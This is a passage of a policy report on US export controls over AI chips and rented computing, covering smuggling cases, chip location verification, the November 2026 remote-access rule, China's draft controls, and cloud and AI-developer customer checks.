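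If those charges hold up, the maker isn't always a reliable source either. Companies with strict compliance departments still employ people who can gain from a sale, and a manager who knows what the compliance staff ask can prepare the answers.

In October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company on a charge of helping to smuggle over $300 million worth of servers to China (Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*).

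An unresolved investigation in Singapore may involve far more money. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, the company at the centre of the inquiry, and says that some of the chips may have gone to China. A tenth of those chips would be worth $1.2 billion, four times the California figure, but nobody has established that any reached China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have asked for records of the inquiry and that lawmakers are examining whether American officials mishandled it.

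### How many chips?

Court cases include only the smuggling that investigators have found. In 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, tried to estimate the whole trade. It concluded that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody counts smuggled chips, so the researchers had to infer the number from reported cases and other signs of the trade. The median is better read as a rough order of magnitude.

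Using sales documents, the Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had gone on sale in China over three months. If a server with eight chips costs $500,000, that amounts to 2,000 servers, or 16,000 chips. At that pace, sales would total 64,000 chips a year, which is less than half the think tank's median estimate but well within its range. Because the $1 billion figure is a minimum, the actual total could be higher.

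At the same assumed price, the Super Micro charges would cover about 40,000 chips and the California arrest about 4,800. Both figures would be higher if the servers were cheaper. EconoTimes also mentions an inspection involving 2,107 servers in one of the cases, which would contain almost 17,000 chips at eight per server.

The bottom of the think tank's range now looks too low. If prosecutors prove the Super Micro charges, one group will have moved about four times as many chips as the low estimate for all smugglers in 2024, although over a longer period. The cases are much less useful for judging the top of the range, because undetected schemes don't appear in court records.

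In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, told reporters that there was "no evidence" of smuggling (The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*). That was hard to believe then and has been impossible to defend since the Texas guilty pleas. The company's better argument is that diversion is a "losing proposition" for the buyer, because Nvidia provides no service or support for smuggled systems. This probably does make smuggled servers less reliable, but Chinese buyers can judge that for themselves, and the prosecutors' figures suggest that many of them bought the servers anyway.

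### Why checks miss diversion

BIS has few people to look for missing chips. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security noted that one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. For each end-use check, an officer must travel to the buyer's premises, get access and compare the machines there with the export records. Dennis contrasts the agency's small budget with the smuggling it has to police.

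Even a completed check can fail. The Super Micro charges describe dummy machines, which would fool an officer who only counted racks. Officers could respond by switching on a random sample. If a tenth of 2,107 servers were dummies, an officer who tested 20 at random would find at least one dummy about 88 percent of the time. This works only if the officer chooses the machines and the owner doesn't have time to bring the real ones back.

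In many sales, no officer visits the buyer, so the exporter relies on the buyer's statement about who will use the chips and for what. Like a camera reseller, the exporter has little reason to look further. Licensing rules often depend on what the exporter "knows". An exporter who ignores obvious warning signs counts as knowing, but a careful front company can often avoid raising them.

A chip's later movements are even harder to trace. Reselling a server from Malaysia to China requires an American licence, but smugglers don't apply for one. Malaysian companies have generally not had to tell the American government about ordinary resales to one another. By the time an officer comes to check, the original buyer can say it sold the servers to a company that has since closed.

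The November rule should help, because BIS now sees most orders for the five risky countries before the chips leave. It can reject a buyer that was founded two months ago and wants $100 million worth of servers. The agency also threatens import restrictions and tighter licensing against countries that tolerate evasion, which gives their governments a reason to investigate resales. But a licence application still consists of statements by the buyer and seller, which can be false. Smugglers can also move to countries outside the five, or place orders inside the United States, as the Texas defendants did.

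### The ownership rule

BIS keeps lists of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. The best known is the Entity List. A listed company could often avoid the licence requirement by ordering through a subsidiary with a different legal name. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to companies at least 50 percent owned by listed organisations. The rule adds together the stakes of different listed organisations, so a company 30 percent owned by one and 25 percent by another would be covered.

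The 50% Affiliates Rule is not in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended it in November 2025 (*One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2025) and extended the suspension until 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce between the United States and China.

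The suspension matters less for the most advanced chips than for ordinary electronics, because the chips are also subject to the headquarters test, which already covers the subsidiaries of every Chinese company, listed or not. The main gap is in joint ventures. If a listed Chinese company owned half of a data-centre firm in Mexico and a Mexican family owned the rest, it might be unclear whether the firm had a Chinese parent. The Affiliates Rule would settle the question.

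Neither test would catch a front company whose registered owner has no visible connection to China. Exporters would also have to trace owners through foreign company records, which GSA and the Defense Department have struggled to do for just five Chinese companies.

### Asking the chip where it is

If paperwork can't show where a chip went, it may be possible to locate the chip directly. In the usual proposal, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took. Because signals can't travel faster than light, that time limits how far away the chip can be.

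Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to go from a server to a chip and back, it spends at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is at most 5 × 200 = 1,000 kilometres from the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in mainland China, because the closest Chinese province, Hainan, is almost 2,000 kilometres away.

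The method is useful because an owner can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but can't make it look closer, since no signal travels faster than light. Indirect cable routes and router delays also mean that a chip will often seem farther away than it is, even if its owner is honest. A reply after 30 milliseconds puts the chip within 3,000 kilometres of the server, an area that includes Hong Kong. That result would be inconclusive, and the operator would need to try a closer server.

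Accuracy therefore depends on having servers in the right places. TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China* cites Tim Fist, a former engineer, who says the method can identify which country a chip is in. This is easy for Singapore but harder for northern Vietnam. The Chinese city of Nanning is only about 330 kilometres from Hanoi, so a server in Hanoi would need a reply within about 3 milliseconds to show that the chip is not in Nanning.

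A smuggler could also disconnect the chip. Its failure to respond would then be a warning sign, but a chip may also not respond because it is broken, still in its box, or in a secure laboratory with no internet connection. Inspectors would have to follow up each case, which is still a much better use of their time than visiting customers chosen without any information.

### The bill in Congress

Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025. It would require makers of AI chips to add location-verification technology to the chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips,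 and would let it choose among location signals, on-site audits and other methods.

Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the act's text calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the criticism is sound. An owner that can anticipate an audit has time to stage what the auditors will see, as the Super Micro defendants allegedly did.

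In mid-November 2026, lawmakers were considering the bill and two others on chip security for the annual defence act, and they expected the act's final text in December. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor and former physicist who has designed chips, plans a stricter bill for the new year that would require an advanced chip to have a valid licence before it could operate, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report.

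### Is it feasible, and is it safe?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Foster says that Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it, so Foster is the only source for it. His account is still credible, because independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and engineers have built working prototypes on the H100.

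In December 2025 Nvidia also announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could show which country the chips are in. Nvidia would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America. Software that customers run themselves wouldn't be enough, because a smuggler has no reason to turn it on. Location verification needs to be a condition of sale or part of the chip's built-in software.

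The industry's objection about scale is stronger. A laboratory prototype doesn't show how many honest customers a system covering millions of chips would wrongly flag each week. That is a better reason to start with the five countries where BIS already sees a high risk than to not start at all.

Privacy objections are stronger the more the system records. Checking only whether a chip is outside China reveals much less than the temperature and power data that chips already report to their operators. Customers would still be right to object if the same channel carried information about their work, so the law should limit what the chip sends.

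Nvidia's strongest objection concerns remote shutdown. In August 2025 it argued that building kill switches or back doors into chips would help hackers. Days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company over alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Foreign buyers with similar fears might choose another supplier. Supporters of the bill reply that a location check doesn't require a way to shut chips down. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft bill barred any feature that could weaken a chip's security or disable it without due process, and postponed more invasive measures until after a feasibility study.

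That answers the objection to the Chip Security Act but not to Foster's next bill, under which a chip without a licence would not run. This lock would deter smugglers far more than a location check, since a stolen chip would be useless. But a software error, a hacker or a future administration could also use it to disable a foreign hospital's computers. Congress would do better to see whether location checks work before it adds a lock.

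Tampering is the main technical weakness. If someone extracts the secret key from a chip in Shenzhen and copies it to an ordinary computer in Singapore, that computer can answer every check correctly. The key therefore has to sit in hardware that is difficult to open, and a well-funded laboratory might still get it out. But each chip would have its own key, so smugglers would have to break into every one. That would be slow and would ruin some of the chips, whereas false labels cost almost nothing to print.

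Location verification also doesn't show who is using a chip. A server that stays in Malaysia would pass every check, even if a company in Beijing was running all its work on it over the internet.

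## Can a restriction follow computing that is rented instead of shipped?

A restriction can follow rented computing if the law covers access as well as shipment, and if the company that owns the machines knows who its customers are. American export law did not cover large-scale access until November 2026. Before then, a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy Nvidia's best chips could lawfully rent thousands of them in Malaysia.

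### Why renting didn't count as exporting

Export controls cover things that cross a border, such as a server or a file of source code. A company that rents computing sends its data to a machine abroad and gets the results back, while the chip stays where it is. BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that its rules did not cover supplying computing capacity this way, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS took a similar view of software that foreigners used on an American server without downloading it.

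The advice became a problem for chip controls once companies could train valuable AI models on rented chips. A customer that trains a model in Malaysia can take the weights home and run the model there, so it gets most of the benefit of the chips without importing any.

Under the rules, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needed a licence to receive an advanced chip, but it could rent the same chip from a nearby data centre without one.

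### What Chinese companies rented

By November 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centres on chips that Washington had barred from export to China that April, according to Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Tom's Hardware explained that this was legal as long as a compliant third party owned and managed the hardware.

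The Wall Street Journal described two smaller cases in 2025. In one, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where their employer had rented about 300 servers. They carried the training data on hard drives in their suitcases because that was easier than sending it. In the other, INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, got access to about 2,300 chips that an Indonesian telecoms company had bought. The seller was an American firm partly owned by Inspur, a Chinese server maker under American export restrictions. Each step of this arrangement appears to have been lawful.

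| Case | Reported size | Was the renting lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba and ByteDance, Southeast Asia, 2025 | No reliable public total | Yes, if a third party owned and ran the chips |
| Unnamed Chinese company, Malaysia, 2025 | About 300 servers | Apparently |
| INF Tech, Indonesia, 2025 | About 2,300 chips | Apparently |
| Tencent, through the British company Nscale, Indonesia, 2026 | 6,000 chips | Generally allowed before 19 November; probably needs a licence now |
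| Chinese customers of Megaspeed, Southeast Asia | Unknown | Renting was allowed, but investigators are asking whether chips went to China |

The Tencent deal is part of about $3 billion in leases between Nscale and Chinese customers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources.

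The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, shows how hard it is to separate lawful renting from smuggling. Megaspeed openly sold computing to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere, so its large chip orders had an innocent explanation. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, reports that the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. The Justice Department now leads a criminal inquiry. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia, and Malaysia is checking whether chips left the country. Megaspeed denies illegally diverting chips.

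Chinese companies could also rent computing from data centres in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, believes this is probably happening but found much less information about it. It suggests that Chinese companies prefer other countries because American officials can more easily collect intelligence at home. That is plausible, and it would make a loophole inside the United States less dangerous than the same loophole in Malaysia.

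### The November 2026 rule

According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule, although BIS has to enforce it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just accused the Commerce Department of acting late on Megaspeed, and President Trump suggested Commerce might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If Trump is right, the delay had more to do with diplomacy than with difficulty finding the chips.

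The rule controls the supply of chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide a "significant volume" of computing to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS decides case by case. The requirement also applies to a data centre that bought its chips for other customers and later starts serving Chinese ones at that scale.

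Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". A Malaysian operator might ignore an American regulator, but it will struggle to replace its chips without American suppliers.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Tencent's 6,000 chips in Indonesia each score at least twice as high as an H200, which puts the deal at more than 15 times the threshold.

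A customer below the threshold can still do serious work. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which score about the same as H200s. That run would take about five months on 750 such chips. Building V3 from scratch would take longer, because the figure leaves out earlier experiments.

Linked data centres count together, so one operator cannot keep a customer under the threshold by splitting its chips across the operator's own buildings. A customer that rented 700 chips from each of five unrelated companies would apparently stay under the threshold at each one. It could not easily train one large model that way, but it could run finished models or carry out separate experiments.

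The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what a shopper or social-media user sees next. The Bureau of Industry and Security says these systems don't pose the same threat. But ByteDance and Tencent run huge recommender systems and can use the same chips to train language models. An operator that rents out whole servers usually can't see which program a customer is running, so it would have to rely on the customer's word or on indirect signs.

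American data centres also appear to fall outside the rule, because a chip that Nvidia sells to a cloud company in Virginia is never exported. An American company can generally get chips for a data centre in Malaysia without the new licence for that country, but it still needs a licence to serve Chinese customers above the threshold.

Chinese firms had been trying to reserve capacity abroad before the rule appeared, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reports. Nvidia has since told partners in Southeast Asia that it is temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). It is too early to say how much Chinese use of these data centres will fall. The rule may also change, since BIS is taking comments until 19 January and Morrison Foerster calls the rule's statements about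 the legality of earlier deployments contestable.

### Making cloud companies identify their customers

The rule requires data centres to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. Banks already carry out similar know-your-customer checks to establish who their customers really are.

The Commerce Department had proposed a much broader version in January 2024. It would have required American companies that rent out computing to verify the identity of every foreign customer and of anyone who owned at least a quarter of that customer, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal relied on two executive orders, and President Trump revoked one of them in January 2025. The department does not appear to have issued a final version.

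That proposal would have covered data centres inside the United States, which the November rule seems not to cover. Two bills could also cover them. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department explicit power to regulate remote access to restricted technology. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, and it was still pending in the Senate in mid-November. The act would also give later rules a firmer legal basis, because BIS would no longer have to regulate a service through the sale of the chips behind it.

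The second bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). This could reassure providers worried about sharing customer information. But a provider that reports a customer may lose that customer's business, while a less careful competitor can keep its customers by not reporting them.

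BIS also relies on know-your-customer checks in China, where buyers of H200s must screen remote users. A company in Beijing would have to turn away customers, perhaps including the Chinese military, on behalf of the American government, and BIS has little chance of finding out whether it does.

### China's draft controls stop at the server

On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own controls on 23 AI technologies. A Chinese developer would need permission to deploy a restricted model on servers abroad. Foreigners could still use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface, because the draft doesn't count that as an export. Technology that developers have already released openly would be exempt.

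This is close to the position BIS took in 2009, and it suits China's interests because a developer can earn money from foreign customers while the weights stay on servers in China.

The draft could make things harder for foreign governments, though. The Department of Homeland Security's main complaint about DeepSeek was that employees' questions went to servers in China. If the draft becomes final, a Chinese company with a closed model would need a licence to run it in Frankfurt, where German customers could keep their data, but would not need one to serve them from Hangzhou. Anyone could still run DeepSeek's published weights.

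### AI companies' own limits

Developers of closed models also decide who may use them. OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of supported countries, and China is on neither. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions. It said companies from those regions had kept using its models through subsidiaries in other countries.

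Anthropic's ownership limit resembles the Affiliates Rule, which BIS has suspended until January 2027. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Dublin may therefore be free to receive ordinary American electronics but not to open an account with Anthropic. A company can adopt such a rule quickly because it is choosing its own customers, but it has fewer ways than BIS to check who owns them, since it can't inspect premises or demand records from a foreign registry.

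Resold accounts weaken these limits. A reseller opens accounts in a permitted country and passes on its customers' requests, so the developer sees only the reseller. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange over 16 million messages with Claude, and that services reselling access had helped. That averages about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks, so no single account had to look unusual.

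Anthropic found the activity by looking for patterns across accounts, such as similar requests and shared payment details. That suggests a developer can detect a large, co-ordinated user even when each account is registered under a false name. A shadow API with a few hundred unconnected customers would be much harder to detect. Closing an account also has little effect if the reseller can open another the same day.

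### Who works on the government's cloud?

A government that rents computing knows the provider's name but may not know who operates the system. In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems.

The department required people with access to its sensitive data to be American citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft met this requirement with "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances, many of whom worked for subcontractors. An engineer in China described the work to be done, and the escort entered the commands. ProPublica found that escorts often lacked the skills to tell whether a command was harmful. Microsoft said that the engineers had no direct access to customers' data and that it had disclosed the arrangement to the government. But according to ProPublica, a security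 plan that Microsoft gave the department mentioned escorts but not China.

Section 889 would not have caught this, because Microsoft was not a banned company and the problem was where some of its staff were located, not who made its equipment. Nobody had to hide anything behind a false brand, because the department had approved Microsoft and left the staffing to it.

Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers on Defense Department systems within days of ProPublica's report. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a review and, in August, an outside audit of the escort programme. In September the department changed its cloud requirements to bar staff in countries it regards as adversaries, and in December Congress wrote a similar ban into the annual defence act. ProPublica had also reported that China-based staff supported cloud systems used by civilian departments, which a law about the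 Defense Department doesn't cover.

The new ban is sensible because it covers the risk itself, whichever company employs the engineer. A ban that applied only to the prime contractor would have missed the escorts' employers. But the department still relies on the provider to say where its engineers are. The provider should know this from payroll and login records, so the department could require a list of everyone with access, including subcontractors' staff, and have an auditor compare it with the logs.

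### What a cloud provider can see

A cloud provider knows much more about its customers than a camera buyer knows about the factory that made the camera, mainly because the provider's relationship with its customers continues after the sale.

| Question | Cloud provider | Camera buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Who is on the other side? | An account name, a payment method and internet addresses, perhaps only a reseller's | A reseller and the brand on the box |
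| Who owns that company? | Whatever the customer and company registers disclose | The same, but for a factory whose name may be missing |
| What is the product doing? | How many chips are running, for how long and how hard; usually not the content | Little, without a teardown or network monitoring |
| How often can it check? | Continuously | Usually once |
| What can it do about a problem? | Close the account within minutes | Pay for a replacement |

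Usage is the hardest thing for a customer to disguise. A company that claims to run a small web shop but keeps 2,000 chips busy for three months is probably training a model. The provider can see this usage in its billing records without looking at the company's data.

Ownership is as difficult to establish for a cloud customer as for a camera factory. A Singaporean reseller may be an honest local business with one large client in Shenzhen, and only the reseller's own records would show that client. The November rule covers indirect access, but its reach depends on what the provider knows. Providers should therefore require resellers to name every client above a certain size and allow audits. They could then compare those names with the usage they see.

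Closing an account stops further work, but the provider can't get back a trained model that the customer has already copied.

### Privacy and cost

Identity checks on every cloud customer would require many innocent people and companies to hand over documents, which the provider would have to store safely. A journalist or dissident abroad might have good reason not to give an American company a passport copy that the US government could demand. Foreign firms might also move to providers elsewhere. American companies would then lose business, and American officials would know less about who uses large computers.

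These are good objections to the 2024 proposal, which covered foreign customers of every size, but they are much weaker against the November rule. If an H200 rents for $2.50 an hour, 760 of them cost about $16.6 million a year (760 × $2.50 × 8,760 hours). A customer with that budget is almost certainly an organisation, and spending a few thousand dollars to trace its owners would add very little to the bill.

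Monitoring what customers run on rented computers is harder to justify. Hospitals and banks rent computers expecting that the provider won't read their data, and some encrypt it to prevent that. Checking how many chips a customer rents, for how long and who pays would detect many large training runs without reading customers' data, so governments should ask for those records first.

A high threshold can't protect AI models from resellers in the same way, because copying a model's answers takes thousands of small accounts instead of one large one. Checking the documents of every $20-a-month chatbot subscriber would be expensive and intrusive, and a reseller could still recruit people with genuine documents. Developers would do better to check identity only when an account's request volume or pattern looks suspicious, and accept that some small resellers will get through.
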